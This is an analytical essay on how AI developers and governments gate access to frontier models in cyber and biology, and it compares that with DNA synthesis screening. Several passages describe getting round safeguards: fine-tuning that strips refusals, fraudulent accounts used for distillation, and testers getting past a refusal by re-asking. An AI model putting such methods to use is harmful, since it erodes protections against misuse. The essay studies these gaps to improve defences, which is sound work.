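On 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this after seeing the model's capabilities, and that the company had told officials about the partners' participation.

It is less clear how much say officials had. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, also say the government had approved the first customers, but add that, according to OpenAI, the company shares names and the government gives feedback. A company that wants permission for a wider release will probably treat negative feedback as a refusal.

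The model's cyber skills explain some of the caution. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, OpenAI found that the strongest version, Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

The preview also covered two smaller versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. A rule based strictly on capability would probably have let Terra through, though OpenAI reported cyber gains for all three versions. Officials may have found it simpler to hold back the whole family.

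OpenAI complied with the process but objected to government access reviews becoming the "long-term default", because they kept the best tools from users, including defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a broad release, and the restricted period lasted about two weeks, according to De Mooy.

OpenAI's customers fared better than Anthropic's. The government made its request before the launch, so nobody lost a tool they were already using. OpenAI also had only a short list of partners to identify, while Anthropic had to sort millions of existing users by nationality on a Friday evening.

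### Unpublished criteria and excluded allies

Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, agrees in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials, but she objects to decisions that outsiders can't see or challenge. She asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what people denied access can do about it. She thinks "trusted partner" can work as a political label rather than a technical one. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models and evaluate them, but under powers set out in a published law.

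A customer who fails one of Anthropic's cyber checks knows what the company asked for, but an organisation left off the list of GPT-5.6 partners couldn't know whether officials distrusted it, OpenAI had never proposed it, or there wasn't room. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan call this selection process an improvised licensing system and warn that, without criteria or appeals, the government could favour some companies over others.

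Hurel also expects other countries to draw conclusions from the June shutdown, which showed allies that they could lose a frontier model overnight. That gives them a reason to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. Many of the popular open-weight models are Chinese, and Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. An order meant to keep dangerous abilities from foreigners could push some of them towards models with no checks.

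The complaint about excluded allies applies most clearly to the directive of 12 June. Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention the nationality of trusted partners, so officials could include foreign ones. Hurel's third worry, which she calls capture, applies to both measures. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate alone with the government, and a company that has just had its best models shut down is in a poor position to refuse a request described as voluntary.

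The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Such a law could let the government suspend a model for a few days while experts examine an urgent report. That would address most of the security concerns behind the directive without making access depend on nationality.

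### Ownership, location and false accounts

Anthropic had its own limits on foreign customers before the government intervened. It doesn't offer its models in some regions, and in September 2025 it extended this policy to companies whose owners are based in those regions. A rule based only on location would let a company in an unsupported region sign up through a subsidiary elsewhere. An ownership rule also covers that subsidiary because of where its parent is based.

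These rules and the June directive can treat the same person very differently. The table shows whether each rule, on its own, would let a customer use Fable. The directive's column follows the wording of Lutnick's letter, which covered both exports to any destination and access by foreigners.

| Customer | Location rule | Ownership rule | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| American criminal in Ohio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
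| German engineer at a German firm in Berlin | Yes | Yes | Only with a licence |
| German engineer in Berlin whose firm has a parent company in an unsupported region | Yes | No | Only with a licence |
| American working for a US firm in an unsupported region | No | Yes | Probably only with a licence |

Rules based on nationality, ownership or location would not stop an American criminal in Ohio, because none of them depends on what a customer intends to do. The ownership rule best fits the fear that a rival state will use its companies to get hold of a model, since the state may have power over the parent company and, through it, the subsidiary. It is also the hardest to apply. Banks employ staff to find out who controls a company, but an AI company that accepts thousands of business customers a day would have to rely on what most of them say about themselves.

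Limits based on location have a similar weakness when the product is a remote service. The US government faced this problem with computer chips, because a Chinese company can rent them in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. In November 2026, the government issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, according to the Associated Press article *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

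Some customers lie to get around these limits. In 2026 Anthropic reported that outsiders had used fraudulent accounts for large-scale distillation, collecting its models' answers to train rival models. Someone who plans to do this from an unsupported region won't give a true address, and if Anthropic closes one false account, the others keep working.

The report comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in keeping rivals from copying its work. It is good evidence that people can get past a check that relies on what they declare. But it can't show what share of them succeed, because Anthropic can count only the false accounts it has found, and nobody knows how many other people saw the regional limits and gave up.

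Checking single requests for danger wouldn't have solved the problem either, because a copier may want thousands of ordinary answers about law or programming, each harmless on its own. Signs of copying are more likely to appear in the volume of requests, or in many accounts that ask similar things in similar ways, so a provider has to compare accounts. Document checks help by making each false account harder to create. Under OpenAI's limit of one verification per person, a copier who wanted a thousand verified accounts would need a thousand people or a thousand convincing sets of identity documents.

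State-backed hackers can also use borrowed identities and front companies, and they have the money for them. Hurel cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Nationality limits keep out the engineer in Berlin much more easily, because she gives her real nationality when asked.

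## Biology: screening the order and the customer together

Companies that make DNA to order also have customers who may lie about who they are, but they can see exactly what each customer orders. A researcher sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Most orders are for ordinary research, such as work on medicines or diagnostic tests, but a few match parts of dangerous viruses, bacteria or toxins. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, an overview from the US health department's preparedness agency, people without a peaceful purpose could buy and misuse such sequences.

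Gene synthesis companies began screening orders long before AI companies had anything similar. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol because the government had given them no specific guidance. The first federal guidance came in 2010, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece from AEI, a Washington think tank.

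### From the order to the parcel

The company first compares the order with a database of *sequences of concern*, meaning those that come from regulated germs and toxins or could help make an organism harmful. If nothing matches, it normally makes the DNA without asking what it's for. If something does match, staff check that the customer is legitimate, which means that he works where he says he does and that his laboratory has a plausible use for the sequence. If they can't confirm this, they refuse the order.

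US rules from 2024 also call on manufacturers to report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their computer systems, according to a summary in AGORA's *NSTC/OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

Some customer checks apply to every order, however harmless the sequence. The manufacturer needs to know who is buying and where the parcel is going, and it compares the names with government lists of people and organisations it may not supply. It should also notice odd behaviour, such as a buyer who won't name an institution. Because the buyer may not be the person who will use the DNA, ASPR's *HHS Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* covers institutions, end users and third-party vendors separately.

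Suppose a university virologist and the founder of a month-old start-up both order a gene that makes cells glow. If neither is on a prohibited list, both get it. If they both order a fragment of a regulated virus, each has to explain why. The virologist can point to her publications, her laboratory's safety approvals and a colleague who will vouch for the project. The founder may have an equally good reason but much less evidence to support it, so he will probably wait longer and may be refused.

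In this combined design, the company uses the sequence to decide how closely to look, then decides whether to ship the order based on what it learns about the customer.

### What each half misses

A sequence match shows that the DNA could be dangerous, but not why the customer wants it. Vaccine developers need sequences from the same viruses that an attacker would want. A company that only compared sequences would have to refuse vaccine developers or supply everyone.

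The database also covers only dangers already recognised. Biologists are still discovering which genes make organisms more harmful, sometimes in organisms that no law regulates. Under the 2024 US framework, manufacturers should try to screen for these sequences too, and databases should grow as scientists identify new ones, according to an FAQ from the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University. But dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a careless addition can flag a lot of ordinary research.

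Checking only the customer fails for other reasons. A respectable university can employ a dishonest researcher, and an honest researcher can lose control of her account. Relying on this check alone would also require the company to question every customer closely, including the thousands who order nothing dangerous.

An institution's name can also be misleading. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked five cases of biological work that could support weapons development. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes one that involved a grant application presenting the researchers as civilians, although the work was linked to a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned with new identities. The company's classifier had caught the request because of its content, which a new identity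 doesn't change.

### US and UK rules in late 2026

In April 2024, the US government published its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the requirements are a condition of federal funding for life-sciences research. The framework works mainly through the buyer, since scientists who take this funding may buy only from manufacturers that follow it. This restriction doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories.

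In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal departments to revise or replace the framework. In early September 2026, ASPR's website still had a notice that it would add the new framework once it was available. The order also asked for legislative proposals within 180 days, partly to address research without federal funding. ARI, an advocacy group, welcomed that step in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and urged the White House to involve Congress sooner.

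The delay has made the requirements for manufacturers uncertain. The 2024 framework was due to widen its definition of sequences of concern from 13 October 2026, after a government group had assessed the science. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* told customers to expect stricter screening of short DNA strands from that month, but the government had already promised to revise or replace the 2024 framework. A manufacturer could reasonably prepare for the stricter rules or wait for the new ones.

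The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what Britain's science department, DSIT, expects of everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA. The guidance is voluntary, as the minister Lord Vallance confirmed in a written answer in February 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics*, 2026), but users must still obey the law on dangerous pathogens and toxins. DSIT and RAND Europe, a research institute, have surveyed users about screening policy, so the government may change its approach.

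Voluntary screening protects the public only where manufacturers take part. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June 2026 life-sciences researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for a legal duty to screen orders and keep records. The American think tank piece argues for the same duty on commercial grounds. Responsible companies already pay for screening, so a rule for everyone would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

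Even a duty on all manufacturers would not cover laboratories that make DNA on their own machines, because no outside company sees the order. The 2024 framework therefore calls for the makers of these machines to build in a check that runs before each sequence is made. The check can compare sequences, but it is poorly suited to establishing whether the user has a good reason for making them.

### OpenAI's programs for biologists

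AI companies use a similar combination of checks, but in a different order. A DNA company checks the sequence first and examines the customer closely only if there is a match. When an AI classifier flags a biologist's question, she usually can't get an answer by explaining herself, because her organisation must already have been approved.

OpenAI runs several programs for this purpose. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application for a program that lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate biological work. Organisations that need its strongest biological models apply for GPT-Rosalind instead. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes what may be an earlier scheme, for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. Its members get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated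 with weapons. OpenAI doesn't explain there how this scheme relates to the other two.

Applicants for Trusted Access for Biology Research must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. A vaccine institute that wants help with vaccine data passes this test easily, but a property company that suddenly wanted to study viruses would have to explain why. OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

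The approved uses are broad, including drug and vaccine development, clinical work, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably covers investors assessing a biotech company. OpenAI limits each customer to the activities in that customer's application.

The terms also deal with dishonest staff. They refer to channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. Suspension and third-party claims work much as they do under Daybreak. A large drug company probably has the staff controls already, but a six-person start-up may have to appoint one of its own staff to watch for insider threats.

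### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. Only businesses in the United States could apply at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure settings.

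The program now has two tiers, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* calls Discovery and Research. The table compares them with the company's broader biology program and with Anthropic's equivalent, which opened later.

| Program | Models | Who can apply | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Mainline models | Organisations | Use for the biological work in the approved application |
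| Rosalind Discovery (OpenAI) | Rosalind 5.5 | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements | Everyday scientific work, with the tier's own safeguards and stricter monitoring |
| Rosalind Research (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of organisations | The same, with additional review for Discovery members who want to move up | Frontier biological work |
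| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Life-science professionals | Safeguards that allow more biological work |

A biotech company that wants help with reading papers, writing analysis code and planning experiments can get all of it through Discovery. If it later wants GPT-6 Rosalind Research, it needs a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery members more closely than Research members, whom it has checked more thoroughly. That is sensible if OpenAI does learn more about customers from the further review.

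An academic laboratory at a US university can apply through a separate plan. The head of the lab or a designated lead applies, and approval doesn't extend to the rest of the university, even to people with the same email domain. The plan doesn't include the API, which a lab would need to connect the model to its own software.

Both tiers limit access to internal work by authorised staff. As with Daybreak, a company can't build GPT-Rosalind into a product for its own customers. In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research is also switched off for the first two weeks, while administrators decide which approved staff may use it.

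OpenAI restricts access to the models but not to all the tools around them. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* announced a free plugin that connects models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Anyone can use it with an ordinary OpenAI model, so a student without approval can still search the same databases.

OpenAI's routes to access in biology all go through an organisation or a laboratory, but in cybersecurity an individual can qualify for its lower tier. A freelance bioinformatician is therefore worse off than a freelance penetration tester, even with an excellent record. This is harsh but has some logic. Nobody can recall a pathogen the way a software company can patch a flaw after somebody exploits it. An institution can also supervise its staff in a way that an AI company can't.

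### Anthropic's broad block and the way around it

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it did this because its tests indicated that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere. As in cybersecurity, the company accepted false alarms to release the model sooner.

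A narrower block was hard to write, as the company's example shows. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only questions about how a toxin affects the body can't easily distinguish such a project from an attempt to poison someone.

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions then triggered about 85 per cent fewer switches to a weaker model. Patients could get more help with laboratory results, and doctors with clinical questions. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

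The new classifier helped patients, whose questions differ from an attacker's, but did little for the professional virologist, whose questions may be identical.

For a while Anthropic offered her only cheaper access to the weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published in late August, offered 10,000 free or discounted places to laboratories whose principal investigator passed a verification check. The check proved the applicant led a lab at an academic or non-profit institution, but passing it didn't reduce the biology safeguards on Fable. Anthropic was meanwhile building a separate access program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants.

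Anthropic has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which vetted life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities, including those of its strongest model, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The 30-day data retention on Mythos models applies to them too. Some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing exemption, but Anthropic doesn't mention one for life scientists. A drug company may therefore have to let an outside firm store its questions about an unpatented molecule, at least until Anthropic finishes a system that leaves the data with the customer.

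Anthropic's test results suggest that the safeguards matter more than the choice of model. On a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 per cent, and the earlier Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1 per cent. A trigger based on the Mythos name would have applied to users of Mythos 5.1 but not to users of the higher-scoring Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Anthropic's program also covers Opus and Sonnet when their safeguards are reduced.

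Outsiders can do little to check Anthropic's judgement of how dangerous its models are. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside testers a near-final version to study other dangers. The reviewers also think the company's conclusion relied largely on subjective evidence. If Anthropic has overestimated the danger, the virologist is waiting for approval she shouldn't need, and if it has underestimated the danger, even the checks on approved users may be too light.

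### Specialised models and sensitive data

Some biological AI models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures and then predict or design new ones, rather than answering questions in English. Many are free to download, so their developers have little control over users, as with any published weights.

Another option is to control the data such models learn from. Axios reports that an international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on the sensitive biological data developers can use for training. Such controls could limit a model's dangerous skills even if its developer later made it freely available. Few people train these models, so the controls would apply to far fewer people than a check on every user. But they would also slow honest researchers who study the same diseases.

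The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, already handles requests for some sensitive research material. Researchers who apply must explain who they are and why they need it, and the most hazardous material gets the strictest review. This is closer to the DNA companies' approach than an AI subscription is, because reviewers can consider a particular file and project. But IBBIS can't take a file back once somebody has copied it.

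### The trial of novices

These programs all assume that a model can give an attacker enough help to be worth restricting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial published in February 2026, tested part of this assumption in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 participants with little relevant experience attempted a series of tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

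With groups of about equal size, that is roughly four people with AI against five without. The AI models clearly didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed even a near doubling of the success rate. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95 per cent range for AI's effect on that rate from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

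The trial is a reason not to tie a capability-based trigger to general biological knowledge, at least for models of that generation, because participants could get plenty of information and still fail in the laboratory. Checking everyone who asked about viruses would have inconvenienced many students to stop a few novices who would probably have failed anyway. It makes more sense to check users when a model can make up for missing laboratory skill, for example by working out why an experiment went wrong and what to try next. OpenAI advertises help with laboratory troubleshooting as a feature of GPT-Rosalind, which is a better reason to check the model's users than its general knowledge of biology.

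The result also supports screening DNA orders. Even someone with excellent advice needs the physical material, and a DNA company can examine their order without knowing which AI model they used, if any.

The trial's results apply much less to trained biologists, who already have the skills the novices lacked. A model might therefore help them with a harder part of the work. Anthropic is also worried about state weapons programs, which can hire experts and equip laboratories. A beginner's failure is poor evidence of what such a program could do with the same model.

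The trial also cannot settle where to set the trigger for the models of 2026. Its participants never used Fable 5 or GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and Anthropic says Fable can now give operational support on some complex biological tasks. That claim comes from the company's own assessments rather than a comparable trial with novices, so nobody knows how much this support would help a beginner in a laboratory. A new trial would take months to run and publish, and by then the companies would probably be selling newer models. They therefore have to set the trigger using faster, less realistic tests and adjust it when better evidence arrives.

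## Fine-tuning rights and model weights

Fine-tuning rights and model weights are harder to supervise than access to a more permissive chat model, because they let a customer change the model itself. When a biologist passes OpenAI's checks, she still uses a model that OpenAI trained and runs, and OpenAI chooses which extra requests it will answer. If OpenAI later decides that it approved the wrong person, it can put her back on the ordinary safeguards. A fine-tuned model may answer requests that neither the developer nor the customer wanted it to answer, and someone who holds the weights can remove the model's refusals without telling anyone.

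### Accidental damage

If a law firm fine-tunes a model on its old contracts, the model may refuse fewer harmful requests than before, even though the contracts contain nothing dangerous. One explanation is that refusals depend on a fairly small part of the weights, which training for another purpose can overwrite. Researchers still disagree about how clearly a model's safety can be separated from its other skills.

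In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present their own software for repairing such damage and cite earlier studies that found the effect in several families of open-weight models.

A model can refuse less often without being good at causing harm. A small model that no longer refuses to write an exploit may write one that doesn't work. With a stronger model, refusals may be the main thing stopping a user from getting a working exploit, so losing them would matter more.

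The effect also varies between models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning made one model, UltraMedical, consistently safer but made three others (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) less safe. A provider therefore can't tell from a customer's purpose how safe the fine-tuned model will be, so someone has to test it.

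An honest customer who finds that fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals can often repair or limit the damage. Some of the methods that Seth and colleagues collected patch a finished model in seconds by comparing its weights with reference copies. Others change the training so that it does less damage. All of them depend on the customer wanting the model to refuse, so they don't help when a criminal has fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals.

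### What a host can inspect

A host that screens a customer's data before training can catch openly harmful examples, but screening does little to prevent accidental damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which 100 harmless examples were enough to severely weaken a model's safety. A filter for toxic text would not flag such examples.

Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning through its Azure cloud service, tests the finished model as well as the training data. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a 2025 guide that covers GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-4o, the company checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if it finds too much. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and checks its answers for the same kinds of content. Customers can't deploy a model that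 produces such content too often, and they can't change the thresholds.

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many examples in any category fail, according to its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. The company tells the customer which categories failed. It also blocks some training files before the testing stage.

Both companies designed these tests around content that moderators of any chatbot worry about. Microsoft's four categories don't include hacking or biological weapons. A model fine-tuned to write exploits could probably pass, since working code contains no hate or violence. OpenAI has a category for instructions on illegal acts, with shoplifting as its example, and this might catch a request for malware. OpenAI's guide doesn't list the test questions, so it's unclear whether they would catch a model that had become unusually good at finding software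 flaws.

Some customers report false alarms. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer wrote that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe, although OpenAI's own moderation tool had flagged none of the entries and the same file worked with an older model. Another, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, reported that a dataset had passed the tests once and failed later with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to fix this. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these accounts, but the second complaint is plausible. Fine-tuning changes a model unpredictably, so a model close to the pass mark could easily fail.

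As a last safeguard, the host can shut down a fine-tuned model that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI used the same power in a routine retirement of old models when it scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026. Customers who had built products on them had to move to something else.

### Who may fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped letting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model start doing so on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also shut out organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train new models until 6 January 2027, and can use their existing ones until OpenAI retires the base models.

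OpenAI gives no reason there, and the motive may be commercial. Its fine-tuning guide doesn't mention an identity check either. In the meantime, access depends only on whether the customer has already used the product. A fraudster who fine-tuned a model in spring and kept using it could still train another in autumn, while a hospital that had just signed up could not.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists mostly administrative conditions. As of May 2026, a customer needed an Azure subscription, a project and the right role within it. An ordinary user could train a model, but only someone with an owner's role could deploy it. These conditions help a company control its own staff but give Microsoft little information about the company. The listed prerequisites don't include identity verification.

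The choice of models is a tighter limit. The OpenAI models that any Azure customer could fine-tune were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and o4-mini, all from 2024 or 2025. Fine-tuning for GPT-5 was available only in a private preview, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 by then. Microsoft may have been thinking of cost or demand, but keeping the strongest models out of fine-tuning is still a capability-based limit. It makes an unsafe fine-tuned model less dangerous without requiring checks on the customer's identity.

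Microsoft also hosts fine-tuning for several open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, offers fine-tuning of open-weight models too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker became generally available in December 2025 and that customers can send test prompts to a model while it is still training. A host can refuse to train one of these models for a suspicious customer, but the customer can download the same weights and train them elsewhere. Doing so requires suitable hardware and some skill, so the refusal will stop casual users more often than determined ones.

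### Three ways to hand over weights

Developers can provide model weights by asking users to fill in a form or accept a licence before downloading them, by installing the model in one customer's controlled environment, or by publishing them for anyone to download.

| Arrangement | Who gets the weights | What the developer can see | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download after a form or licence | Anyone who completes the form or accepts the terms | At most, who took the first copy | Take legal action, if it can find the person |
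| Customer's controlled environment | One known organisation | Whatever the contract makes the customer report | End the contract, demand deletion, withhold new versions |
| Open release | Anyone | Nothing about private use | Publish a safer version, which nobody has to install |

The first and last of these can be very close in practice. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released a model called Inkling, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights are on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Anyone who downloads the weights agrees to the conditions in Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). This gives the company a legal claim against a user who breaks the conditions, but doesn't require the company to know who the user is.

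The developer would learn a little more from a form that collects each applicant's name, employer and country. If the developer checks the answers, it can turn some applicants away, and the rest know that their names are on file. But if a professor passes the check and stores the weights on a shared university server, a student can easily copy them and pass them on to people who never filled in the form.

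Thinking Machines Lab is much stricter with its proprietary models. Its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* allow customers to send requests to these models but forbid them to fine-tune the models or obtain the weights. The company can also withdraw a proprietary model at any time, which it can't do with Inkling.

Installing a closed model in a customer's own environment falls between hosting it on the developer's servers and releasing its weights publicly. A bank that won't send client data to an outside company might want to run the model in its own data centre. The developer could limit the model to certain machines, require background checks on the staff who maintain them, and inspect the building. There would be few such customers, so the developer could check each one carefully.

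A customer-based check matters most here because it is the last one the developer can make before handing over the weights. It needs to cover the customer's security as well as its honesty. An honest bank with poor security can lose the weights to a thief or a disgruntled administrator, and from then on the arrangement is no safer than an open release. The developer therefore has to consider what a stranger could do with the weights, even if it knows the bank well.

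Developers worry about their lack of control over open-weight models, but users like these models partly for that reason. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a customer can host such a model privately, adapt it, and build on it knowing that the provider can't change or retire it. Customers who lost their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 would presumably have valued that assurance. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also needs access to the weights.

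### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can't screen customers when it releases model weights openly, so it has to judge the release by what the most dangerous person who downloads the weights could do with them. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

Developers had usually reported how often a new open model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong test, because an attacker will alter the model first. On one of the paper's biology tests, the released version of the larger gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, the model beat the human experts' score.

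The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they made a version that refused almost nothing and trained others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release the altered weights.

Overall, the altered models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered and had rated below its "High" level of danger. Human experts were still better at finding mistakes in biology lab protocols. On external tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight rival. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology with existing open models. It gave this kind of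 comparison more weight than in earlier launches because it would have few ways to intervene after the release.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but one flaw in the comparison makes gpt-oss look riskier than it is. OpenAI altered only gpt-oss, not the rival models, so the rivals' worst case is probably worse than the results suggest, and gpt-oss probably adds less risk than it appears to.

I find the standard itself easier to object to than the measurements.

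A model passes if it adds little to what is already public, so a series of releases can each pass and together add a lot. OpenAI also ran its test with 2025 methods, but the weights will still be available to people with better methods.

Removing dangerous knowledge before release would be a more lasting protection, if it worked. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half, then compared the model with o4-mini, which had no such cut and was about as capable in general. It found no substantial difference in biology. But halving the data is a mild measure, so this is weak evidence about what a much stricter filter would do.

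### The withdrawn US rule on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have controlled exports of some closed weights. It combined both kinds of trigger. The capability trigger was a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. The customer trigger depended on the destination and the home country of the company receiving the weights, with exceptions for companies from the United States and certain allies.

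The rule did not restrict open weights. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a model to one well-guarded data centre abroad, but not to publish its weights openly. This is odd from a security standpoint, but it follows from US export law, which generally doesn't cover published information.

The department announced in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. That ended the plan for a standing threshold, but export law can still apply to weights. In a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the department demanded a licence for two named models without any such threshold. A similar letter about weights would avoid much of the legal doubt about hosted models.

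### How long a gate is worth keeping

A check on a closed model achieves less once anybody can download an equally capable one. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. For the newer estimate, it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, and identified the closed models that had performed about as well.

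The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or reverse-engineering a program. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

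DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the separate tasks but did worse on the simulated network attack. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

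Price and safeguards gave little protection. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

If the same lag applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open model would have matched it between August and November. AISI warns against such predictions because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. A later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart supports the warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber work. Kimi K3 also helped develop exploits without refusing. The gap in scores can't be converted directly into months, but it suggests that open models don't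 catch up at a steady pace.

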